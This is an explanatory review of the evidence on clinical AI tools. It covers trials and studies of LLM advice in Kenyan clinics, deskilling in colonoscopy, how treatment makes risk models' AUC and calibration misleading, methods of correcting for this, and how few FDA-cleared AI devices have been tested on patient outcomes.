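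No patient received the advice, so these percentages describe what could happen if a doctor treated the answer as complete. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without prompting, and actions that the answer only implied were often graded as missing. The cases had all puzzled a primary care doctor enough to ask a specialist, so the severe-harm rate in routine visits could be quite different.

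The researchers also ran a randomized study with 101 US physicians in general fields such as family and emergency medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary resources but no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they chose. Plans scored higher on the same ratings when the physicians had access to GPT-5.4. But the physicians often left out its good recommendations, and even with its help they scored below many AI systems working alone. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 recommended to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4.

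The physicians and the LLM missed different things, which is desirable in a second reader. But many physicians made little use of the LLM, and when they did consult it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. The researchers did not plant errors in GPT-5.4's answers, so we can't tell from the study how often a doctor catches bad advice.

### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

Agweyu and colleagues studied how clinicians responded to harmful advice in real visits. Penda Health, a company that runs clinics in and around Nairobi, had added a button to its record system that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and returned advice. Most of the staff were clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. A panel of Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the full version of the advice.

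The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%). It considered 37 of these a major safety concern and 78 a minor one. Wrong medication was the most common problem. Clinicians appeared to adopt the harmful advice fully in 25 of the 115 visits and partly in 42, so at least part of the advice reached the final record in 67 visits (58%).

Comparing the advice with local guidelines would have caught at most 14 of the 115 harmful responses. The panel judged that all but 14 of the 1,469 responses mostly or entirely followed those guidelines.

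Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful guidance than on helpful guidance. When clinicians' own first notes contained a risk, the LLM's advice led them to remove or reduce it only about 22% of the time.

Automation bias may explain less of that contrast than it seems to. When the researchers re-examined the major cases, they found that in most of them the LLM had endorsed or failed to flag a mistake already in the clinician's notes, and that many were judgement calls. One reviewer had contributed ten of the 37 cases. A clinician "adopts" an endorsement by doing nothing, but she usually has to change the plan to adopt good advice. Some of the 67 errors would therefore have reached the record without the LLM, which failed to catch them but did not introduce them.

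Follow-up reviews found no adverse outcomes from the harmful advice, which is reassuring about quick harm but weak evidence about delayed harm. Only 14 of the 1,469 patients were 60 or older, and the most common complaints were coughs, colds and other respiratory problems, so few visits would have involved the long-term preventive treatment where a mistake takes years to show. The study also had no comparison group without the LLM, so a slightly slower recovery would have been hard to detect.

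### A correct diagnosis after harmful steps

A reviewer who sees only the end of a case can miss what went wrong earlier. A patient may leave hospital with the correct diagnosis even though she went a day without an urgent drug or was at one point due to be sent home too soon. Chen and colleagues replayed 300 cases in stages to see how often AI systems would make such mistakes. The cases were 96 heart admissions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from an American database called MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases called ASCENT. At each stage, the AI system had to choose tests, treatment and next steps using only what clinicians could have known by then. Clinicians rated a sample of the results.

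| Cases | Correct diagnoses reached through at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm |
|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% |

Seven AI systems were given the Chinese hospital cases and four were given the others, so the rows aren't directly comparable between hospitals. GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its hospital cases, but it also made a potentially harmful decision in 35.2% of those correctly diagnosed cases. The most common failure was again an omission, this time of an urgent action.

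No patient was exposed to these decisions, and a treating doctor would have stopped some of them. The estimates are also imprecise (43% to 67% for the Chinese hospital), and they depend on harm ratings, on which clinicians often disagree. Still, a hospital that judged these systems by their final diagnoses would have missed most of what worried the raters.

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone catches an error. They took 150 first errors and let the AI system that made each one continue under different kinds of feedback. When the feedback only rejected the decision and asked the system to reconsider, the error was gone at the next stage in 24.8% of cases. When it explained the problem and gave the right action, that rose to 73.6%. But within two stages, a new and unrelated unsafe decision followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the simple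 rejections. One possible reason is that the AI systems kept applying a correction after new test results had made it out of date. A doctor who overrides software that manages a case over several days would need to keep checking its later decisions.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A doctor can check a tool's work only while she can still do that work herself. The letter by van de Sande and colleagues responded to a Polish study with the same title. In that study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined whether routine use of AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy without it. Four centres had introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

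The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After it arrived, they found one in 145 of the 648 patients examined without AI (22.4%). The fall was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it.

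This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, and the doctors may have been more hurried. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American gastroenterologists, Zhou (2025) points out that the study lacked data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find.

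In the examinations done with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before they had any AI. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, in which case part of the fall was not due to lost skill. Or perhaps the doctors had become so much less attentive that the software couldn't make up for it. Budzyń and colleagues note that the later group included more men, which should have raised the rate, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), so if the doctors did miss more adenomas, they seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous ones.

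If the loss is real, it also affects the randomized trials of polyp software. Doctors in those trials often examined some patients with AI and others without. If using AI made them worse at examining patients without it, the trials would overstate the software's benefit.

Van de Sande and colleagues argue against retreating from AI because of the result. They say that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and can give more attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. This becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the tool fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice without it. In their published reply, the Polish researchers called their own work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

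A larger study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
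| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. A temporary dependence on the software could explain both this and the Polish result, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI, and may never have relied on it. The margin of error still allows for a fall in their rate to about 23%.

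Other evidence is broadly consistent with the Norwegian study. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and an accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors tend to improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. A lasting loss therefore looks unproven, but a hospital that uses a tool every day has more reason to worry about a temporary one, because its doctors are in the same position as those in the Polish study.

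### What patients can notice

A doctor may see a patient for ten minutes every few months, while the patient lives with the treatment every day. The patient may be the first to notice that something is wrong, if she can feel it and has some reason to connect it to the treatment. The examples below show how easily these conditions can fail.

| What happens | What the patient notices | What she probably concludes |
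|---|---|---|
| A new antibiotic causes a rash within two days | The rash | The drug caused it |
| A drug for back pain does nothing in six weeks | No relief | The drug doesn't work, or her back is a difficult case |
| A blood-pressure drug makes her gradually more tired | Tiredness | She is getting older |
| A plan leaves out a follow-up scan | Nothing, unless someone told her to expect one | No news is good news |
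| A wrong risk score keeps her off a drug that protects bones | Nothing until she breaks a wrist | She was unlucky to fall |

Lack of improvement is a useful sign that a recommendation may be wrong when treatment is meant to make the patient feel better, as with pain, breathlessness or low mood, but not when treatment is preventive, as with statins.

Patients also notice changes that the treatment did not cause. Suppose 10 in 100 people would become unusually tired over six months anyway, and a drug adds two more. All 12 complain, and neither they nor their doctors can tell which two the drug made tired. A doctor who dismisses all the complaints will miss two cases of harm, but if she stops the drug for all 12, 10 people lose a treatment that wasn't making them tired.

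Patients can catch some omissions if they know what care to expect. A woman who knows that she should have a scan by March can ring the clinic in April if she hasn't had it. But if the AI tool left out the scan and the doctor didn't notice, nobody will have told her that she needs it. Patients who act directly on a chatbot's advice are in an even weaker position, because they have to do all the checking themselves, usually without medical training.

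### Doctors working alone also make mistakes

Silent errors would still occur without the AI tool. In the Kenyan clinics, the panel found safety concerns in 547 of the 1,469 notes (37%) that clinicians had written before they saw any AI advice. In 137 of those notes, the possible harm was severe or life-threatening. Clinicians also kept a potentially harmful plan in 420 visits, and in 362 of those the LLM's guidance had been helpful.

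*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a later version of the tool across 39,849 visits at Penda Health clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Errors were faults that physicians found in the notes. Several of the authors work for OpenAI, which makes the underlying model. In NOHARM, a plan to do nothing carried more potential for severe harm than the advice of any LLM tested.

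In the visits that Agweyu and colleagues reviewed, the LLM led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in 118 cases, while harmful advice appeared in the final record in 67. These counts favour the LLM, and its advantage is larger if some of the 67 mistakes were originally the clinician's. But the counts give a corrected dose of a cold remedy the same weight as a missed cancer, and they include only the harms that a panel of physicians could recognize from the notes.

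## How treatment changes the data that would reveal a harmful tool

A hospital can store a tool's predictions and later compare them with what happens to the patients, which lets it look for harm without relying on doctors to spot wrong recommendations. In the earlier statin example, this comparison would have exposed the scores that were too low.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is less reliable when a prediction changes a patient's treatment. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, contrast medicine with weather forecasting, where a forecast has no effect on the weather. A prediction of septic shock prompts a doctor to give fluids and drugs. If the patient stays well, the prediction may have been wrong, or the treatment may have worked. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk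 prediction algorithms*, use the term *confounding medical interventions* for treatments that are given because of a prediction and change the predicted outcome.

### A harmful tool whose accuracy improves

Treatment decisions can also make a prediction come true. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from patients it would help and treating patients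 who don't benefit.

This invented example illustrates the effect on the AUC. Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 70 of the slow group and 50 of the fast group survived six months. Under the new policy, 70 of the slow group still survive that long, but only 30 of the fast group do, so 20 more patients die within six months.

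To find the AUC, the centre pairs each survivor with each patient who died. Many pairs tie because this model gives only two scores, and each tie counts as half.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors | 120 | 100 |
| Deaths | 80 | 100 |
| Pairs of one survivor and one patient who died | 9,600 | 10,000 |
| Pairs in which the survivor had the better score | 3,500 | 4,900 |
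| Pairs with equal scores | 4,600 | 4,200 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The unchanged model's AUC rose because patients with the worse score now do even worse, so the score predicts survival better. A manager who saw only the AUC might recommend the tool to other hospitals.

The AUC would even be higher under this policy than under a harmless one. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours, the centre could have withheld it from that group instead. The same 120 patients would have survived, 100 patients would have avoided the side effects, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

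### A useful tool that looks broken

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients at high risk of a heart attack and 100 at low risk, and none of them takes a preventive drug. During follow-up, 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have a heart attack. The hospital then introduces a tool that identifies the high-risk patients, and doctors give them all the drug. In the next group of 200 similar patients, 20 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the low-risk patients have a heart attack.

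The tool has prevented 20 heart attacks, but its AUC has fallen from 0.70 to 0.60. High-risk patients used to have four times as many heart attacks as low-risk patients and now have twice as many, so the score predicts heart attacks less accurately.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much treatment can distort a model's measured accuracy. They took a published model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, and assumed that doctors treated some of the flagged patients who had originally gone untreated and that this sometimes prevented the predicted event. As they made treatment more common and more effective, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, although the model was as good as before. The AUC fell because treatment had prevented most events among patients with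 high scores, so the remaining events were mainly among patients with low scores.

A hospital that took such a fall at face value might abandon the tool or retrain it on recent data. The retrained model could then predict that these patients will do well without accounting for the treatment that made the difference. Michigan Medicine's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* describes a simulation based on 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston. Retraining could help at first, but it could also make the models worse by disrupting the relationships they had learned between patients' symptoms and outcomes.

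Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients whom a model gives at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives 9% to a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so he doesn't get ECMO, and he dies. After several years of such decisions, the hospital retrains the model, and the prediction for similar patients drops to 0%. Even if ECMO had improved enough in the meantime to save some of them, the hospital would have no data to show it.

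### Why the same change in AUC can mean benefit or harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved when these reversals occur in a deliberately simple setting. They made four main assumptions:

- Patients differ in one feature with two values, such as slow or fast tumour growth. Each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't, and either has the predicted outcome or doesn't.
- Before the tool, doctors treated everyone or no one.
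- With the tool, doctors treat only patients whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, so one group gets treatment and the other does not.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.

The predicted outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack. Let *p*₁(*x*) be the chance of that outcome for patients in group *x* if they receive treatment, and *p*₀(*x*) the chance if they don't. Let old(*x*) equal 1 if doctors treat group *x* under the old policy and 0 if they don't, and define new(*x*) the same way for the new policy.

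A model is *harmful* to a group if the group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one. When the predicted outcome is good, this happens in exactly two situations:

- old(*x*) = 1, new(*x*) = 0 and *p*₁(*x*) > *p*₀(*x*), which means that the group loses a treatment that helped
- old(*x*) = 0, new(*x*) = 1 and *p*₁(*x*) < *p*₀(*x*), which means that the group gains a treatment that hurts

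When the predicted outcome is bad, the inequality signs reverse. These conditions don't include the model's accuracy, so a high AUC on past patients, even at several hospitals, doesn't guarantee that using the model will help anyone.

A model is *self-fulfilling* in their sense if its AUC stays the same or rises after release, so a self-fulfilling model isn't necessarily harmful. They proved that if the treatment never makes the predicted outcome less likely, that is, if *p*₁(*x*) ≥ *p*₀(*x*) in both groups, the model is self-fulfilling. If *p*₁(*x*) < *p*₀(*x*) in both groups, the AUC falls. (Both results also assume that the outcome is neither certain nor impossible in either group.)

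This happens because the tool directs treatment to the group with the higher predicted chance of the outcome. If the treatment makes the outcome more likely, the gap between the groups widens and the AUC rises, as it did when radiotherapy improved survival. If the treatment makes the outcome less likely, the gap narrows and the AUC falls, as it did when the preventive drug reduced heart attacks.

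Because only one group's treatment changes, the hospital can tell whether that group got better or worse by checking whether the AUC rose or fell. To do this, it must also know the old treatment policy and which patients the tool selects.

| Patients selected for treatment with the tool | Patients treated before the tool | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the best predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
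| Those with the best predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with the highest predicted risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those with the highest predicted risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy policy belongs in the top row and the preventive drug in the bottom row. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that a model could harm patients while its AUC rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects.

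Few hospitals fit the assumptions well enough to rely on this table. Doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the tool arrived, most scores have many possible values, and doctors don't always follow them. With more than two groups, a tool might help some patients and harm others, and a single AUC couldn't separate the two. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such cases to future work. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a tool released without proper evaluation may have done harm, not for evaluating new tools.

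### What calibration adds

A model is *calibrated* if its predicted risks match how often the event occurs. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, for example, 20 in 100 should have the event. In symbols, the average of *Y* among patients with *f*(*X*) = *a* should be *a*, where *f*(*X*) is the predicted risk and *Y* is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Unlike the AUC, calibration depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

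Both hypothetical tools lost calibration after release. The radiotherapy model predicted that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive, but 30% did. The heart model predicted that 40% of high-risk patients would have a heart attack, but 20% did.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that a model calibrated both before and after release has not changed the outcome it predicts. If a group's outcomes match the same prediction before and after release, they haven't changed. For every group, then, either old(*x*) = new(*x*), so treatment stayed the same, or *p*₁(*x*) = *p*₀(*x*), so treatment makes no difference to that outcome. A tool that predicts heart attacks must therefore lose calibration if its use prevents them.

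Van Amsterdam and colleagues go too far in concluding that a model that stays calibrated is useless for treatment decisions, because such a model may still spare patients a treatment that wasn't working. If the cancer centre had withheld radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, but those patients would have avoided the side effects.

The direction of a calibration gap is more informative than a change in the AUC. Fewer patients survived than predicted in the radiotherapy example, and fewer had heart attacks than predicted in the other. If nothing else had changed, those gaps would equal the effects of the tools. But in a hospital, sicker patients, a new drug or a coding fault could produce the same gap.

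Adjusting the predictions until they match recent outcomes, which is the usual fix, can also hide the harm. If the cancer centre lowered its prediction for fast tumours from 50% to 30%, the model would be calibrated again, and the centre would come to expect the 20 extra deaths.

### How past treatment misleads developers

Treatment can distort a tool's data before anyone uses the tool. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicted deaths among hospital patients with pneumonia so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk, probably because hospitals had given them intensive care. Sending them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low. A test on past patients would not have revealed this danger, because the predictions were right for patients who received that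 care.

QRISK3, a later version of the heart-risk calculator involved in the English coding error, has a milder form of this problem. A GP deciding whether to offer a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. But the developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up, so a patient may have a low score partly because similar people later took the drug.

Once a tool is in use, its alerts may also affect the data that go into its next prediction. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded the use of BEACON, a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in an intensive care unit in Bern. Laboratory testing increased after its alerts. The estimated risk also fell as patients' last laboratory results got older, even among patients who deteriorated within eight hours. An alert that leads to a blood test could therefore change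 the next estimate even if the patient's condition stays the same. The records alone can't establish that the alerts caused the extra testing, because patients who are getting worse are likely to have more alerts and more tests.

### Ways to correct for treatment, and what they cost

The simplest correction, scoring the tool only on untreated patients, can mislead because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose the tool predicts a 40% risk of heart attack for a group of 100 high-risk patients, and 40 of them would in fact have one without the drug. Doctors give the drug to 80 and leave out the 20 who look healthiest. If 2 of those 20 have a heart attack, the observed rate is 10%, and the tool's prediction looks far too high even though it was correct for the whole group.

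Van Geloven and colleagues give a real example of how untreated patients can differ from treated ones. PREDICT, a New Zealand model, estimates a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease over five years for one 75-year-old smoker who takes blood-pressure drugs. If her doctor changes the entry to "no drugs", the estimate falls to 11%. It falls because people without a prescription tend to be healthier in ways the model leaves out, not because stopping the drugs would make her safer. A model built only on untreated people would also estimate her risk at about 11%.

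Feng and colleagues show that monitoring untreated patients can still work if treated patients would, without treatment, have fared the same as untreated patients with the same prediction and other recorded factors. It can also detect a change if doctors' choices about whom to treat distort the results by a constant amount. In the heart example, a rise from 2 heart attacks to 6 among the 20 healthiest-looking patients would still be a warning if doctors kept choosing in the same way.

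If doctors treat nearly everyone the tool flags, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remain to check. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, this heavy reliance substantially delayed detection when risks had changed mainly among high-risk patients. It made little difference when risks had changed as much among low-risk patients, most of whom still went untreated.

A hospital can also hide the tool's output for some patients, chosen at random. Their doctors decide without it, so the tool can't influence their outcomes, and the hospital gets a fair comparison group. Ansari and colleagues object that once a tool is part of standard care, patients without its output may be at greater risk or receive less than their share of resources. This objection is strongest if the tool is known to help, which is often uncertain.

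Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a test before release in which researchers give people random predictions and check whether the predictions change their outcomes. The test needs very large groups to find small effects, and few hospitals seem likely to give doctors random risk scores for real patients.

Running the tool in the background without showing anyone its output is safer. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for adding AI models to medical records, recommends these silent trials for checking a model and its data connections. The trials measure accuracy before the tool has affected anyone's care, but they can't show how doctors will respond to it.

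Hospitals can also try to calculate what would have happened without the tool. Ansari and colleagues first estimate how many more patients received treatment because of the tool and how much the treatment changed their risk. They then use this formula:

event rate in flagged patients without the tool = observed event rate in flagged patients − (tool's effect on the overall event rate ÷ share of patients flagged)

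In the heart example, the observed rate in flagged patients is 20%. The tool flagged half of the 200 patients and prevented 20 heart attacks, so its effect on the overall rate is −10 percentage points. The corrected rate is 20% − (−10% ÷ 0.5) = 40%, the same as before the tool. In Ansari and colleagues' simulations of a million patients, the corrected figures closely tracked the true ones, even when the uncorrected figures were far off.

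The formula works only if the estimate of the treatment's effect is right. If the hospital believed that the drug cut the risk by 30 percentage points instead of 20, it would calculate a corrected rate of 50% and conclude that the tool was underestimating the risk. An estimate based on ordinary records could be wrong because doctors had unrecorded reasons for treating patients. The method also assumes that the tool makes one prediction per patient and affects care only through its alerts. Anyone who can fill in the formula already has an estimate of the tool's effect on patients, which matters more than the tool's accuracy. The corrected accuracy is still useful for noticing when the model itself gets worse.

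Van Geloven and colleagues propose that developers build tools that estimate each patient's risk with and without the treatment. This requires suitable trial data, or records of every important factor that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Doctors sometimes take a shortcut by entering the blood pressure they expect after treatment into an ordinary risk calculator. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study based on the PREDICT data, warns that this isn't expected to give an accurate answer.

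Finally, a hospital can monitor patients' health instead of the tool's accuracy. The cancer centre would have seen deaths rise from 80 to 100 per 200 patients, regardless of the AUC. But deaths can also rise because of a bad flu season or a change in who gets referred. If deaths stay level, the tool may be inaccurate, doctors may be ignoring it, or there may be no good treatment for the problem it predicts.

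When an alert appears only above a certain score, *DEPLOYR* suggests comparing patients just above the cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be very similar except for the alert, so a difference in their health can reasonably be credited to it. But the result applies only to patients near the cut-off, and a hospital may not have many of them.

### Whether this has happened with a real tool

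The cancer centre in van Amsterdam and colleagues' paper and the ECMO unit in Balcarcel and colleagues' paper are hypothetical, and the fall in AUC to 0.24 comes from a simulation. None of these papers documents a case in which an AI tool in routine use harmed patients through a self-fulfilling prediction.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues do point to real practices where it could happen. For example, doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating people with small-cell lung cancer who have a poor outlook. The researchers also suggest that successful treatment could partly explain the poor accuracy results for a widely used sepsis model, but they don't test this.

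The closest evidence concerns doctors' predictions. Doctors may withdraw life support from a patient who remains in a coma after a cardiac arrest if they expect a very poor recovery. The patient then dies, which fits the prognosis whether or not it was correct. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* points out that doctors therefore can't learn from a wrong prognosis, even when withdrawing treatment was reasonable.

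*Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 comatose patients, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed these deaths and judged that 913 of the patients (64%) had a chance of recovery. Not all 913 would necessarily have recovered, and nobody can check the experts' judgments against what would have happened if life support had continued.

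Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, avoided much of this problem by studying 101 patients who were still in a coma after three days and whose life support continued for at least four weeks. Of the 29 patients who had a good outcome a year later and whose pupil and corneal reflexes had been tested in the first week, 5 had shown neither reflex. If doctors had withdrawn life support because of that sign alone, all five would probably have died, and the sign would have appeared to predict a poor outcome every time.

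But no patient with at least two unfavourable test results within 14 days had a good outcome, so a pessimistic prognosis based on several tests may usually be right. However, the study had to leave out patients whose life support ended early. Their test results were at least as bad as those of patients who did poorly, which suggests but can't prove that few of them would have recovered.

The lack of a documented case involving AI is only weak reassurance, because a hospital that checked the AUC of a self-fulfilling tool would find it steady or improved and would have little reason to investigate further.

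## What randomized trials have found about patients' health

A randomized trial can reveal that a tool's predictions are self-fulfilling, because it shows what happens to patients treated without them. But few medical AI tools have been tested in a trial that measured patients' health.

### How many AI devices researchers have tested on patients

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial, and only 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three of the 34 trials mainly measured a patient outcome, such as death, serious illness or the ability to manage daily life. Another 28 mainly measured accuracy or a surrogate for patient outcomes, and three measured processes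 such as workflow. Only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a trial.

Abulibdeh and colleagues put much of the blame on incentives. Companies bring most AI devices to the American market by showing that each is "substantially equivalent" to a device already on sale, which usually doesn't require a new trial. Investors in young companies also tend to reward regulatory clearance more than proof that patients benefit.

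More than three devices have probably had patient-outcome trials. The researchers took trial registrations from links in the FDA's device summaries, but couldn't open every summary in full. A summary covers the evidence behind a clearance, so it is unlikely to include a trial that a university began afterwards. The researchers also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names together with words such as "mortality", but that search would miss papers that describe a device without naming it. Studies that companies never published are missing too.

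The review seems to have missed at least one large trial. The Swedish MASAI trial tested Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as FDA-approved breast-screening software, but the review counts no trial that took place in a single country outside the United States. An earlier study reported by MedTech Dive also found more evidence than the review did. It counted 148 devices that developers had tested prospectively, meaning in patient care or on data collected after the test began. Of those, 22 had been through a randomized trial.

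Some devices, such as software that only sharpens scans, may not need a trial that measures patients' health. The FDA's list also leaves out many tools that influence treatment, including some risk calculators and LLMs. Still, 22 randomized trials is a small number for an industry with more than a thousand products.

### Better notes in Kenya, but no clear difference in health

The best-known trial of an LLM in ordinary care took place at Penda Health, the Kenyan company whose clinics Agweyu and colleagues studied. The trial used a newer version of the tool, AI Consult, which automatically checks the notes as the clinician writes them. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor concern and red for a critical one.

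*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* tested AI Consult in 16 clinics from April to July 2025. The investigators randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it, and 9,691 of their patients took part. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days without knowing which group they were in. The main outcome was treatment failure, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or having a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Two physicians independently judged each reported event.

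Treatment failed in 102 of the 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and in 94 of the 4,654 in the comparison group (2.0%). Although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77. Because failures were so rare, that means roughly 23% fewer failures with AI. The *95% confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 (about 45% fewer failures) to 1.08 (8% more). This range includes no difference, so the trial can't establish whether the tool helped.

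The raw and adjusted figures probably conflict because the groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 trial patients saw a clinician who had the tool and 401 saw one who didn't. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If Zimmerman's patients were already sicker, they would raise the AI group's total even if the tool helped them. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

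| Treatment failures | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 5 of 500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics together | 35 of 1,500 (2.3%) | 32 of 1,500 (2.1%) |

In this example, patients with the tool do better at each clinic but worse overall, because two thirds of them attend the clinic where failures are common. The trial's adjusted analysis largely avoids this problem by accounting for the clinic. It also accounts for the individual clinician, because one clinician with many patients and many failures could otherwise distort the total.

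The adjusted result is therefore the better guide. It amounts to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The investigators also lost contact with 90 patients, 61 in the AI group and 29 in the other. Their outcomes could affect the result, since there were only 196 failures in total.

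The investigators had planned the trial to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from a tool that checks notes. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, estimates in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

AI Consult had a clearer effect on the notes. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. They also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, and rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians fully followed 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The reviewing physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 284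 cases.

Since most of the advice was good, many of the unjustified responses probably came from clinicians not following it. The tool might have helped patients more if clinicians had used it fully. But a hospital that adopts a similar tool should expect its own staff to ignore some good advice.

Fourteen patients in the AI group died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other group, and an independent review found that the tool had not caused any of the serious events. The investigators describe the tool as safe in the trial's summary, but they also warn that the lack of a difference is not evidence that the two groups were equally safe. There were so few events that the confidence interval runs from 70% lower odds of death or hospitalization with the tool to almost double the odds. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial,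 and two of the investigators hold stock options in Penda.

Korom and colleagues found that clinicians made fewer errors with an almost identical tool, but their study didn't find a clear health benefit either. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

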